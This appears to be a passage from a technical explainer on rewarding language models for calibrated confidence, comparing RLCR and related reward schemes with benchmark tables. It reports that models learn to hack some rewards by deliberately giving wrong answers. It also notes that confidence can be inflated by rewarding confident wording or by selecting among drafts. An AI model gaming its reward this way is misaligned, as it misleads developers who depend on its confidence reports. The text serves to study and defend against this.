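| Log score only | ln q | ln(1 − q) | Whenever the model is unsure |
| Right or wrong, plus log score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | When the best answer has less than about a 65% chance |
| Right or wrong, plus twice the Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | When the best answer has less than a 50% chance |
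| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | Never |

Tan and colleagues found that models do learn this trick in practice. It appeared on some questions in ordinary datasets when the rewards allowed hacking, while the other rewards resisted it. Developers who train for calibration therefore also need to track accuracy, because confidence scores can look excellent even when a model is hacking the reward.

*Rewarding Doubt* uses the log score alone and prevents deliberate errors in a different way. The model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed and changes only how the model states its confidence, so deliberate errors bring no benefit. The average reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is also highest at q = p. The log score penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence earns −4.6 under the log score and −0.98 under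 the Brier score. At 100% the log penalty would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the confidence just below that.

Rewards for honest confidence are closely related to the rule for declining. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering has a positive expected score only above 80% confidence. Averaging the quiz score over all values of t, with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward. Stating 70% confidence is therefore equivalent to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 0.7 and declining in the rest. This lets the developer choose the threshold after training.

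Developers can also choose which way a model should err. RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues tested several alternatives, including one that gives a model that reports confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The model still earns the highest average reward by reporting its actual chance of being right, p. But when p is 0.7, reporting 0.9 lowers the average reward by 0.13, while reporting 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. In their experiments, models trained with such rewards tended towards underconfidence, which is the safer error when a wrong action is much worse than an unneeded check.

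### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training on the same questions. They also tried training a second model to judge the first one's answers. The last two columns are averages over six benchmarks that weren't part of the training:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC, ECE | Accuracy, other benchmarks | AUROC, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54, 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54, 0.40 |
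| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50, 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50, 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72, 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60, 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, second model | 63.0% | 0.66, 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58, 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69, 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68, 0.21 |

Rescaling can improve calibration but not ranking. RLCR improved both, and it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. However, the token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did. They were poorly calibrated, but a developer with a few hundred marked answers could have rescaled them, so RLCR offers little over this simpler method on familiar questions. RLCR has a clear advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no other method got above 0.60. But its calibration error there was 0.21, which is large enough to put many answers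 on the wrong side of a threshold, so the developer still has to recalibrate for a new task.

RLCR did less well on mathematics, where it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 but had an AUROC of 0.67, well below the second model's 0.78. A version of RLCR first trained on 500 written examples of how to analyse doubts also reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

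Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. The analysis lengthened the response from 113 tokens to 249, so leaving it out may be sensible when the agent has to state its confidence at every step. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

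The proof that stating honest confidence earns the highest average reward doesn't guarantee that training will teach a model to do it. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% increases the average reward by 0.10 under ordinary training but by only 0.03 under RLCR (from 0.01 to 0.04), so a weak model gains little from learning to answer better. Xuan and colleagues designed their revised reward to avoid this problem. It gives a higher reward for a right answer than for a wrong one even when the stated confidence is close to zero.

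Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.586 and a calibration error of 0.346. They report that training substantially improved calibration, including on tasks outside the training set. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement achieved an AUROC of 0.821 and a calibration error of 0.113 without any training. The trained model's advantage over that method is partly that it uses less compute, because it needs only one answer.

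### Selecting and training on a signal

Optimising a confidence signal can make it less informative, depending on what is rewarded. RLCR rewards confidence that matches whether the answer was marked correct, and the signal became more informative. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident wording whether or not the confidence is justified, training on those scores can raise confidence without improving the answers. Training a model to get a high score from a hidden-state probe would carry the same risk, since the activations could change in ways that raise the score without changing the answers.

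Selection can distort a signal without any training. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of draft answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. The signal is high for 80% of drafts on easy questions and 20% of drafts on hard ones. High readings then belong to right answers 78% of the time, so a developer can correctly label them "78%". Now let the agent write ten drafts and return one with a high reading if there is one. On a hard question, the chance that at least one of the ten gets a high reading is

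1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The agent now answers nearly every question with a label of 78% confidence, but only 62% of those answers are right. The drafts are no worse and the confidence signal is the same, but the agent had ten chances to get a misleadingly high reading.

The same thing can happen when an agent restarts or keeps reflecting until its confidence passes a threshold. As with early stopping, the remedy is to calibrate the whole procedure on its final answers instead of on single drafts.

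A trained confidence signal can still help choose among answers. Damani and colleagues drew several answers from the RLCR model and found that a vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate than a plain vote, averaged over seven benchmarks. The weighted vote also beat picking the single most confident answer. This fits the example above, because a vote doesn't depend on one confidence score that happens to be high.

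The RLCR paper also uses a test for overconfidence that needs no marked answers. When only one answer can be right, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. If a model gives Utzon's age as 55 with 80% confidence and as 54 with 70% confidence, at least one of those confidences is too high, whatever his real age was. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar benchmarks they were often higher, though still closer to 100% than those of the ordinarily trained model. A developer can run this test on live questions to find where a threshold needs resetting. However, a total of 100% doesn't prove that the confidences are right, because a model can divide it among wrong answers.
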